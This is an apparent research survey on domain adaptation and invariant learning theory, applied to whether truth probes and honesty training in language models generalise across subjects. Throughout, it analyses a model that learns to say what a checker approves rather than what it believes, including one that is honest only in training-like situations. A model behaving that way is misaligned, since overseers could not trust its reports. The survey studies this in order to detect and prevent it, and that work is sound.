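The sum alternates between 1 and 5/6, so its minimum, λ, is 5/6. The rule that rejects everything is perfect on the source and wrong on every target point, so its target error is 1. Adding its source error, half the divergence, and λ gives an upper bound of 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals that target error. With 1,000 points in each domain, half the divergence would be only 0.001, but λ would be 0.999.

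This shows that one rule fails. To cover every learner, Ben-David and colleagues add a second world, in which all the target points have the label 0. The learner sees the same data in both worlds. If its rule accepts two of the six target points, it gets four wrong in the first world and two wrong in the second. Whatever rule it chooses, the two error rates add to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. So for any learner there is a world in which it mislabels at least half the target with probability at least 1/2, and more data of the same kind won't help.

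In the second world, λ is 0 because rejecting everything is right in both domains. Assuming a small λ would therefore be enough to identify which world the learner is in. The theorem holds for any class with a finite VC dimension, including linear probes, when the number of possible inputs is infinite.

### Covariate shift is nearly free for truth

The theorem is about labels in general, so applying it to truth is an inference. A fully specified statement includes its date, place and any other conditions that matter, as in "In 2020, the time limit for suing over a simple contract in England was six years". Its truth doesn't depend on where it appears, so covariate shift holds almost automatically. In *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, Urner (2013) makes the same point about grammar, that an adjective is still an adjective in any kind of text.

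The covariate shift assumption only constrains the right answers to inputs that occur in both domains. A chemistry exam and a law exam have no questions in common, so the assumption allows any pattern of right answers in law. Even when two domains overlap, there are usually far more possible inputs than examples, so the two samples will rarely share an input. According to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023), a guarantee needs covariate shift plus either overlap between the domains or a known form for the labelling rule.

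A probe's input is an activation vector, not a statement, so the same input may be less likely to indicate truth in one domain than in another. Suppose a model has learned little about law, and its activations for a legal statement mostly reflect how familiar the statement sounds. If familiar-sounding statements are true 95% of the time in chemistry and 60% of the time in law, the probe should assign the same activations a different probability of truth in each domain.

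### Reweighting can help or harm

If the labelling rule stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, reweighting can correct the mix. This method, also called importance weighting, weights each source example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the source. If a type of question makes up 10% of the source and 30% of the target, each example of it counts three times. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes the strategy as widely adopted. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that its estimates have high variance and that it doesn't apply where the source fails to cover the target.

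One variant does not require exact coverage. It chooses weights that make the source sample hard to distinguish from the target sample using the rules in H. Ben-David and colleagues show that this can fail badly. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with labels that are 1 up to 0.85, then 0 up to 0.95, then 1 again. The target inputs all lie above 0.95, and H again contains the threshold rules.

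Ordinary training sets the cut-off at 0.85, which misclassifies only the last 5% of the source. Reweighting concentrates on that 5%, where the source labels are 1, so the resulting classifier accepts everything.

| Method | Target error if the target labels are 1 | Target error if the target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 0% |
| Reweighting | 0% | 100% |

The target labels can be 0 without violating the covariate shift assumption if source and target points alternate above 0.95, as in the first example. The learner's data are the same in both columns, so they can't be used to determine whether reweighting will make the learner succeed or fail.

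The same construction proves the other impossibility result. λ is 0.10 if the target labels are 1 and 0.05 if they are 0, and shrinking the last two stretches makes λ as small as we like. But half the divergence is 0.95. Covariate shift and a small λ therefore aren't enough for transfer without a small divergence.

A developer could face this choice if 5% of the checked questions were simple legal ones and the target questions were hard legal ones. Giving the simple legal questions more weight helps if hard legal questions resemble them, but hurts if hard legal questions follow the pattern of the other 95%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) constructs a case in which every source label is correct, and selecting the right examples still shifts the learner towards the features that matter in the target. But the developer would need some way to identify those examples.

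### Coverage without enough examples

In the 2010 proofs, the target domain lies where the source domain has no examples. Urner acknowledges that failure is unsurprising in that case. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) removes this condition and still finds that the number of examples needed grows without limit as the domain grows.

In the example from Urner's thesis, every target input has at least half as much probability in the source as in the target, so the source covers all the target inputs. The learner also knows that one of two rules, "accept everything" or "reject everything", is perfect on the target, and a single checked target answer would show which. The divergence between the domains is also zero for this class, because the two rules give opposite answers on every input in both domains.

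The difficulty comes from a hidden split of N possible inputs into two equal halves, one labelled 1 and the other 0. The source draws from all N inputs and the target from only one half. The learner can tell which half only if a target input also appears among the labelled source examples. This is the birthday problem, in which two people in a group are unlikely to share a birthday until the group's size is roughly the square root of the number of possible days.

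To get the target error below 10% with 90% probability, the learner needs at least about √(0.69 N) examples across both samples, or about 830,000 if N is a trillion. With that N and 1,000 examples from each domain, the chance that any input appears in both samples is about one in a million. This result doesn't contradict the upper bound, because each of the two rules mislabels half the source, so λ is 1/2.

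Similar real statements often have the same label, so Urner adds a smoothness condition, which limits how quickly labels can change with distance. For inputs in a d-dimensional cube and a smoothness constant L, the N in the formula becomes (L + 1)^d. With L = 2, labels can switch from 0 to 1 only over at least half the cube's width, but in 100 dimensions the learner may still need about 6 × 10²³ examples. The activations of a large language model have thousands of dimensions, so assuming that nearby activations have similar truth values would be far too weak by itself.

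Ben-David and Urner also describe settings in which most of the examples can be unlabelled target questions, which are easy to collect. Coverage does protect a system that already performs well on the source. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that if every input's source probability is at least C times its target probability, then under covariate shift the target error is at most the source error divided by C. With C = 1/2, a system that errs on 2% of source questions errs on at most 4% of target questions. The hard construction is consistent with this bound because its source labels follow no pattern, so no learner can get a low source error without memorising them. For a system trained on chemistry and used on law, C is 0, so the bound gives no guarantee.

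### What a pretrained model might add

These are worst cases, and a defender of transfer can reply that nobody trains a language model on arbitrarily labelled points. A pretrained model is already more likely to learn some rules than others. If the rules it tends to learn are ones that track the truth, it may learn the correct one even when the training data fit several.

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) formalize this reply in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. They measure a learner's average error over a probability distribution on combinations of source, target and labelling rule, rather than its worst-case error. The best learner assigns each target input the most probable label given everything it has seen. In the twelve-point example, if both worlds are equally likely, no learner can get its average error below 50%. If one world has a probability of 95%, the best learner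 can get its average error down to 5%.

One of their examples shows how much it can help to know the structure of the candidate rules. The inputs lie on a circle, and every candidate rule divides the circle with a straight line through the centre. Opposite points always have opposite labels, so labels from one quarter of the circle determine every label in the opposite quarter, where the learner has no labelled examples. In a neighbouring quarter, the best learner still errs 12.5% of the time on average. A model that represented truth the same way in every subject would offer a similar advantage.

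But the impossibility theorems apply to every learner, including a pretrained model together with its training procedure. The model's preference only determines which of the two worlds it fails in, so the defender has to argue that we live in the other one. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often can't specify the required probabilities precisely.

The average error can also mislead, because the developer deploys a single model. Rules A (truth) and B (the checker's approval) differ only on 30% of target questions. If training produces A 80% of the time and B otherwise, the average target error is 0.2 × 30% = 6%, but the deployed model's error is either 0% or 30%.

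There is some reason to expect a helpful preference for subjects such as law. Pretraining text contains many legal statements, most of them presumably sincere, whereas the learner in the theorems sees no target labels. In the discussion under *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano thought GPT-3's pretraining was fairly likely to supply an adequate preference, but he was more sceptical about other domains. Pretraining text also records what people believed, which is a poor guide on questions that people commonly get wrong.

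B isn't the only rival. A commenter in the same discussion put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They objected that a policy of giving coherent but often inaccurate answers also fits the training data, as does every degree of inaccuracy between that and full honesty. Christiano replied that a model could hardly stay coherent without understanding what the terms mean to people. A comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes another possibility, in which the model translates its knowledge into human concepts and works out its answer from those, losing whatever they can't express.

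Developers might try to build in a preference for truthful models. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a diamond under camera surveillance and two situations with identical footage, in one of which the diamond is gone. A model that predicts a human viewer's conclusion says "yes, it's still there" both times, while a model that reports what happened gives different answers. Rewarding more variable answers would favour the truthful model, but it would also favour a model whose answers varied for reasons unrelated to the diamond.

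To show that a model prefers the truth, a test needs questions on which rules A and B disagree and someone knows the right answer. A held-out domain where the checker is always right can't show this, because a model following either rule would pass. A better test would train a model on laypeople's labels in subjects they understand, then use specialists' answers to grade it on a subject where laypeople have common misconceptions.

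The preference must also be strong enough to survive training. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) considers an answer that may be correct in one situation and is fabricated in another, when the supervisor lacks the resources to check it in either. An honest model would give the answer in the first situation and abstain in the second. Since the supervisor's reward can't depend on which situation the model is in, the paper proves that no algorithm optimising that reward can converge on honest behaviour in both, even if the model has documents that reveal the situation. Training would push a model that started out honest towards treating the two alike. Tests of a pretrained model's preferences therefore need repeating after the reward training, on several subjects where the true answer differs from the approved one.

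## Learning a rule that holds in several domains at once

A developer with correct answers in several domains can learn from how the domains differ, but ordinary training makes little use of these differences. It pools all the examples and looks for the rule with the lowest average error, a procedure called empirical risk minimisation. That rule may rely on a cue that works very well in most of the training domains but fails in a new domain. Several methods look instead for an invariant rule, whose output has the same relation to the truth in every training domain, in the hope that this relation will also hold in a new one.

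### Features that look the same in every domain

One way to look for such a rule is domain-adversarial training, which hides the domain from the classifier. One network turns each input into a set of features, and a second network learns to predict the input's domain from those features. Training adjusts the first network until the second does no better than chance, while a classifier learns to predict the labels from the same features. This reduces the source error and the divergence, the two terms of Ben-David and colleagues' bound that a developer can measure without labels from the target domain.

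*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which both terms are zero and the target error is 100%. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have the correct label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have the correct label 1. A rule that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as 1 makes no errors in either domain, so the joint error λ is zero.

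Now suppose the network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the domains can't be told apart by their features. But a source input of −0.3, whose label is 1, and a target input of 1.7, whose label is 0, both become 0.7. The labels conflict like this at every point, so any rule that uses the new feature is wrong in exactly one domain at each point. Its two error rates add to 1, which means that a rule with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

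The matching raised λ from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels couldn't detect this increase, because the two terms they can measure look perfect.

Differences in base rates cause more predictable errors. Suppose 50% of source statements and 90% of target statements are true. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any rule that uses them must accept the same share of statements in both. A rule that classifies every source statement correctly therefore accepts only 50% of target statements, and wrongly rejects at least 40% of all target statements.

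| Share accepted in both domains | Least possible source error | Least possible target error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. With Y for the labels and Z for the features, and provided the labels differ at least as much as the features do,

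ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · [d_JS(Y_S, Y_T) − d_JS(Z_S, Z_T)]²

For base rates of 50% and 90%, the distance between the labels is about 0.38. With perfectly matched features, the bound is then about 0.07, much weaker than the 0.40 from counting. The theorem also covers partly matched features, where both errors can be zero only if the features differ between the domains at least as much as the labels do.

A developer can equalise the base rates in a set of test statements by pairing each true statement with a false one. This is harder with a model's own answers, because fewer of them are correct in harder subjects. Equal base rates also don't guarantee a rule that works in both domains. In the example on the line, half the labels are 1 in each domain, so the theorem's lower bound is zero, yet the errors in the two domains still add to 1.

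Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers this way, using three image collections with different proportions of each digit. In four tests, accuracy on the target rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. We would expect this decline from the theorem, but conflicts like the one on the line could also cause it.

### Invariant risk minimisation

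Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that matching the distribution of features across domains is sometimes a mistake, because the features a classifier should rely on may be more common in one domain than in another. They propose keeping the relation between the features and the label the same across domains instead.

Their example is a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, so a network can learn to label green landscapes as cows and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's. Pooling the photographs hides this difference, but comparing the two countries shows that the link between cows and grass varies while the link between cows and their shape doesn't.

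Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from them. R_e is the error in training domain e. The method looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ), such that in every training domain e no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

A representation that includes grass fails this condition, because the best weight for grass is higher in the second country than in the first. The condition is very hard to enforce exactly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. They multiply the predictor's output by a number w, set w to 1, and measure how quickly each domain's error would change if w moved:

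minimise Σ [R_e(Φ) + κ · ‖∇_w R_e(w · Φ)‖²], with the gradient taken at w = 1

If the error would fall with more confident predictions in one domain and less confident predictions in another, the gradients aren't zero and the penalty is positive. The constant κ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, which a network had to sort into low (0–4) and high (5–9). They flipped 25% of the labels at random, so the shape of a digit predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicts the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

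| Method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

This resembles Christiano's problem if the shape of the digit stands for what a model believes and the colour for what a checker would approve. Approval predicts the training labels better than belief does, so a model trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on approval. But approved statements are labelled true 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other, while believed statements are labelled true 75% of the time in both. IRM can use that difference to train a model that relies on belief instead.

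Two training domains were enough because there was only one misleading cue. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows what happens when there are more misleading cues. Suppose textbook wording and a confident tone both tend to be more common in true statements, to a degree that varies by subject. For each cue, the table gives the average score of true statements minus the average score of false ones. The random variation around these averages is the same throughout.

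| Domain | Textbook wording | Confident tone | Sum of the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Law | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medicine | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment scams | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each cue has a different relation to truth in chemistry than in law, but their sum has the same relation in both. A predictor trained with IRM on those two domains will therefore use the sum, since it is invariant across them and improves accuracy. The predictor then fails on investment scams, where false statements sound more like a textbook than true ones do. Adding medicine to the training domains solves the problem, because no weighted combination of the two cues has the same relation to truth in all three.

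Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the inputs are a linear mixture of invariant and domain-specific features, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the best invariant rule if there are more training domains than domain-specific features. Otherwise, its best solution uses the domain-specific features. A rule that uses only those features can even have a lower training error than the invariant rule.

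Their non-linear result is more discouraging. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to a training domain, and all the features everywhere else. It differs from the ideal rule on a share of the training data that shrinks exponentially with the number of domain-specific features, so its penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the training ones, the predictor uses all the features on almost every input. If the domain-specific features are strongly reversed there, the error can exceed 97%. The analogous model for truthfulness would be honest in situations like those in training and follow the checker elsewhere, which is close to what the habit account predicts. The theorem only shows that such a solution exists and scores well, and training might still find a simpler one.

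### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including IRM and domain-adversarial training, on seven image collections. They held out one domain at a time, gave every method the same search over settings, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training matched or beat the alternatives. It also beat the best published results they found on four standard collections, by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. They credit its performance to modern networks and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of each image.

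*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) notes the same pattern on WILDS, a benchmark of realistic shifts between domains. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) covers programs that recognise what people are doing from their phones' sensors. There too, no alternative objective significantly outperformed ordinary training overall, and several did significantly worse in one of the paper's two settings.

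These comparisons may be too pessimistic about truthfulness. In most of the image collections, the domain changes how pictures look, from photographs to sketches for example, but probably not which cues go with which label, so a method for discarding unreliable cues has little to discard. The coloured digits are a closer match to truthfulness, but the later results on them are poor too. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) compares fifteen methods and reports 21.5% accuracy for IRM in the domain with reversed colours, against 21.1% for ordinary training. Only the method that the paper introduces did much better, at 59.9%.

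The choice of settings may explain part of the gap between 66.9% and 21.5%. In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, the network that mostly ignored colour was about 17 points less accurate than the one that used it in the training domains. A developer who picks the settings with the highest training-domain accuracy would discard the better network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings without answers from the new domain. One procedure they describe leaves out each training domain in turn and picks the settings that do best on the omitted domains. For truthfulness, this procedure would favour belief over approval only if the checker was unreliable in some of the omitted domains.

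### Calibration in every domain

A score is calibrated in one domain if a fraction v of the inputs that receive the score v are positive. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, require this of every training domain separately. In symbols, for each score v that the predictor f gives in domain e,

E[Y | f(X) = v, domain e] = v

Suppose a program gives a group of patients at two hospitals a 90% chance of being ill, and 85% of them are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other. The average is right, but the program is miscalibrated at both hospitals, probably because it relied on something whose meaning differs between them, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. A score based on the checker's approval would be miscalibrated in the same way if 95% of approved statements were true in chemistry and 85% in nutrition. If 90% were true in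 both, checking calibration in each domain would not reveal that the score relied on approval, because this test can only detect cues whose reliability varies between domains.

Wald and colleagues prove that calibration in every domain amounts to invariance, meaning that a score has the same relation to the label in every domain. A score that is calibrated in every domain is invariant by definition. Conversely, a developer can remap the values of an invariant score to make it calibrated in every domain, without increasing its squared error in any of them. Requiring calibration also fixes a flaw in the practical version of IRM. In Kamath and colleagues' simplified version of the coloured digits, a rule that still uses colour has no IRM penalty and a lower error than the invariant rule. Requiring calibration in both domains excludes this rule, leaving only the invariant rule and a rule that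 gives every input the same score. To avoid the constant score, the method must also reward accuracy.

One theorem gives conditions under which any linear classifier that is calibrated in every training domain gives zero weight to domain-specific features and stays calibrated in any new domain of the same form. There must be more than twice as many training domains as domain-specific features, and the domains must differ in enough directions that none is redundant, which almost any randomly chosen set would satisfy. The proof also assumes normally distributed features, unlimited data and the same base rate in every domain.

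The last assumption is a problem for truthfulness. Suppose a truth signal fires on 80% of true statements and 20% of false ones in every subject. In a subject where half the statements are true, 80% of the statements that trigger the signal are true, but in one where 90% are true, about 97% are. No single score assigned when the signal fires can therefore be calibrated in both subjects, even though the signal responds to truth in the same way in each. A developer who enforced calibration without first balancing the base rates might discard a good signal.

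Wald and colleagues either adjust a trained model's scores or retrain its top layers with a penalty for miscalibration in each training domain. On satellite images from unseen regions, the penalty raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.6% to 44.2%. On tissue samples from an unseen hospital, it raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.8%, but accuracy without the penalty varied between runs with a standard deviation of 14 points, so this improvement is less certain. Calibration error in the training domains also helped predict which models would fail. Across the models they trained on coloured digits, its correlation with accuracy in the new domain was −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRM penalty.

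### Making new domains out of one

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that began in research on fairness. A score must be calibrated within every group in some large collection, and the groups may overlap. For each group, represented by a function h that is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, the condition is

E[(Y − f(X)) · h(X) | f(X)] = 0

The function h can also take other values, which then act as weights. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lets the weight depend on the label as well as the input, so that weighting can imitate a domain where a cue is less reliable.

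Suppose a checker approves 1,000 chemistry statements, of which 950 are true. A score of 0.95 for every approved statement is calibrated. If each of the 50 false statements is counted four times, only 83% of the approved statements are true (950 of 1,150), and 0.95 is too high. A score that has to remain calibrated under this weighting therefore can't depend on approval alone. This means a single domain can provide some of the variety that other methods get from several, but only if the checker made some errors in it. If all 1,000 statements were true, no weighting would separate truth from approval.

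Wu and colleagues prove that a score is invariant across a set of domains exactly when it is multicalibrated for the weights that make the training data match each domain. The result also holds approximately. If the mean squared calibration error is at most α for all these weights, no rescaling of the scores can reduce the mean squared error in any of the domains by more than 2√α, which is 0.02 when α = 0.0001.

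The guarantee covers any domain that a developer could produce by reweighting the training data with the chosen weights or combinations of them. Reweighting chemistry data can't produce a legal statement that never occurs in it, so the argument has to be about features that both subjects share, such as a model's activations. The developer must also guess which weights the new domain will need. Including every possible weight doesn't work, because no score satisfies all the conditions when the labels contain any noise.

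### How many domains are enough

In the linear theorems, the required number of domains grows with the number of features or cues:

| Result | Training domains required |
|---|---|
| Arjovsky and colleagues, linear IRM | About d − r + d/r, for d observed features and a representation of rank r |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear IRM | More than the number of domain-specific features |
| Wald and colleagues, classification | More than twice the number of domain-specific features |
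| Wald and colleagues, regression | More than the number of domain-specific features, and more than the number of causal features plus two |

If a model's activations contain 500 domain-specific cues, these theorems for classifiers require 501 domains for IRM and 1,001 for calibration. Christiano expected only three groups of questions to be available for training. Under Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem, three domains can eliminate at most two cues. Splitting each group into dozens of subjects produces more domains, but it doesn't help eliminate approval as a cue if the checker is equally reliable in every subject.

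Arjovsky and colleagues consider their own count pessimistic, since two domains were often enough in their experiments. The linear theorems also set a strict requirement, that the rule work in every domain that could arise. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (Dwork, Hu and Shao, 2025) requires the learned rule to work only in most of a larger population of domains. It assumes that the training domains are a random sample from that population and that some rule in the class does reasonably well in every domain.

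Their answer depends on the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, however the set is divided into a first and a second group, some rule in the class does well in every domain in the first and badly in every domain in the second. If this dimension is d and there are n training domains, then with high probability the learned rule does badly in a share of new domains that is at most on the order of (d log² n)/n. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The dimension is 1 if all the domains are sufficiently similar, and it is never much larger than the VC dimension of the class.

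The proof uses a learner that minimises its error in the worst training domain instead of its average error across domains. Suppose one rule has a 30% error rate in every domain, while another is perfect in half the domains and no better than guessing (50% error) in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is 25%, but this learner selects the first because its worst error is lower.

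For rules A (truth) and B (the checker's approval) alone, the dimension is at most 1, and we can calculate the number of domains directly. If the checker is unreliable in one subject in ten, a random sample of 29 subjects has a 95% chance of including at least one that distinguishes A from B. A random sample of three has a 73% chance of including none. Twenty-nine is far fewer than 501, but the calculation assumes random sampling. Developers choose training subjects because someone can check the answers, so the subjects that would distinguish A from B are the most likely to be missing.

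*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives an error bound that does not assume random sampling. The bound adds the average error on the training domains to a term for the distance between the new domain and a weighted mixture of the training domains. It is useful to a developer whose new domain resembles such a mixture, but it gives little assurance about kinds of questions whose answers nobody has been able to check.

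### What honesty training would need

These methods depend on correct labels even more than ordinary training does. Suppose a developer uses a checker's verdicts as labels, and the checker is always right in chemistry but wrong on 20% of nutrition questions. Rule B then agrees with all the labels in both subjects, while rule A agrees with 100% in chemistry and 80% in nutrition. A search for an invariant rule would keep B and discard A as unreliable. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that if people label pictures in much the same way everywhere, the relationship between pictures and their labels is already stable.

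Some of the correct labels must also come from subjects where approval is a poor guide to the truth. A developer might use medical questions where careful trials overturned common opinion, programs that passed review but were later found to have bugs, or forecasts whose outcomes are now known. In each case the developer needs both the original verdict and the eventual truth.

Even then, a model's beliefs may be more reliable in one domain than in another, whereas shape was equally reliable in both training domains of the coloured digits. If the beliefs are right 90% of the time in chemistry and 70% in law, a search for features with an invariant relation to truth may reject belief along with approval. This problem disappears if the model also represents how sure it is and is well calibrated in both subjects.

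Another solution is to label statements by honesty instead of truth. A statement is labelled positive if it matches the answer the model gives under neutral questioning, as in Ren and colleagues' benchmark. This label relates to the model's belief in the same way in every subject, even those the model knows little about, and assigning it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But this assumes that the neutral answers are sincere. If the model gives approved answers even under neutral questioning, the labels again follow rule B.

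An invariant classifier also doesn't make the model honest by itself. To change what the model says, a developer would have to train it on the classifier's outputs, which makes the classifier the new checker. The model could then learn to say whatever the classifier labels true, even where the classifier is wrong.

These methods have been tested mostly on images, sensor data and tables, and there is little direct evidence on language models. Wald and colleagues tested one method, a calibration penalty, on BERT, an early language model. The task was to classify online comments as toxic or not, with demographic groups as the domains. The penalty raised average accuracy across the groups from 63.7% to 80.4%, but recalibrating the scores on pooled data also raised it, to 77.0%. Toxicity is also a judgement about the text itself, whereas the truth of a statement depends on facts that the text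 may not contain. Probes trained on several truth-related tasks are more relevant, but simply pooling the tasks is ordinary training and doesn't require the rule to be invariant.

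## Tests of whether models represent truth the same way in every domain

If honesty is a single disposition rather than a set of habits, a model's internal signal for truth should be similar across chemistry, law and arithmetic. Researchers test this by training a probe on a model's activations in one domain and applying it, without retraining, to another. Their results range from perfect transfer to accuracy no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the domains, the models and what each team counts as success.

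### Training a probe and reading a transfer matrix

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Training a truth probe takes three steps:

1. Collect statements with the labels "true" and "false", or the model's own answers with the labels "right" and "wrong".
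2. Run each one through the model and save its activation vector h at one layer, usually for the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.
3. Find a direction θ, a list of weights as long as h, that makes the score θ · h high for true statements and low for false ones.

Logistic regression adjusts θ until its predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The mass-mean method, which Marks and Tegmark introduced in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), is simpler. It sets θ to the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones (θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻). Fifty labelled examples can be enough, as in *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026).

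To check whether probes could be producing the pattern they detect, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a model random weights in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*. Probes on the random model had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while the same kinds of probe on the trained model reached 1.0.

A transfer matrix shows how well each probe works in each domain. The one below comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), whose probes predict the model's verdict when it checks its own answer. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and TriviaQA is a general-knowledge quiz.

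| Trained on | AUROC on MNLI | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.868 | 0.934 |
| TriviaQA | 0.587 | 0.986 |

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the fair comparison is within a column. The MNLI probe does almost as well on TriviaQA as a probe trained there, but the TriviaQA probe performs close to chance on MNLI. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference. According to the paper, the MNLI probe found a general evaluative signal that is also present in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe relied on something specific to quiz questions.

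### The problem of negation

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, trained a classifier on a model's hidden activations to estimate whether a statement was true, and found that it could learn from several subjects and then judge statements about another. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then showed that such classifiers failed in very basic ways. Adding the word "not" to the statements lowered accuracy by roughly 20%, although the same knowledge is enough to judge both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

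Marks and Tegmark's explanation is that a model may represent both whether a statement is true and how closely its terms are associated. The terms are closely associated in both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can rely on association, which gives the wrong answer on negated ones. Training on statements together with their opposites stops association from predicting truth, so the probe has to rely on truth itself.

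Their experiments with the LLaMA-2 models supported this. In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable from improbable text. The probability probes did worse than chance on datasets where the false statement was more probable, so the truth probes were not simply measuring how likely a sentence was.

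*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later compared the published probes with a classifier that sees only the words of each statement:

| Training data → test data | Accuracy from wording alone | Probe on 13B model | Probe on 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations and their negations → negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" → "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, wording is useless and the probes are nearly perfect, which is good evidence that they detect more than vocabulary. In the bottom row, the wording classifier gets every answer wrong because the pattern it learned is reversed in the new data. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model fails in almost the same way, and the probe on the 70-billion-parameter model does little better than chance.

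Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that a model has two directions related to truth: a general one that separates true from false in any sentence, and a polarity-dependent one that flips when the sentence is negated. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the polarity-dependent one. The two-direction account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

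The choice of layer can reverse a result. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, but in the middle layers it transferred well. The choice of model also matters. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar.

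### Where transfer stops

Transfer is easiest when only the topic changes. *Rift* (2026) trained separate probes to recognise a small model's lies about geography, science and history, and each probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two subjects. But the lies had the same format across subjects, so the probes may have learned this surface structure, a limitation noted in the paper. This concern is serious because the AUROC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including early ones, where Poulis and colleagues found that probes mostly pick up surface features.

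Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, ran a harder test by also changing the kind of task. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, used another model to mark the answers, and trained a probe on each dataset to predict which answers were right. The datasets cover general factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K). Probes transferred among the three factual-recall datasets, but not between these and biology or arithmetic.

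The directions of the probes showed a similar pattern. Cosine similarity is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for directions at right angles. It was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but below 0.5 for most pairs. Azizian and colleagues describe those pairs as near-orthogonal, which is a little strong. Two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so even 0.3 would be evidence that two probes have something in common. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes that could use only a few dimensions. Most pairs of these shared less than 15% of their dimensions, while the pairs that transferred well shared over 30%.

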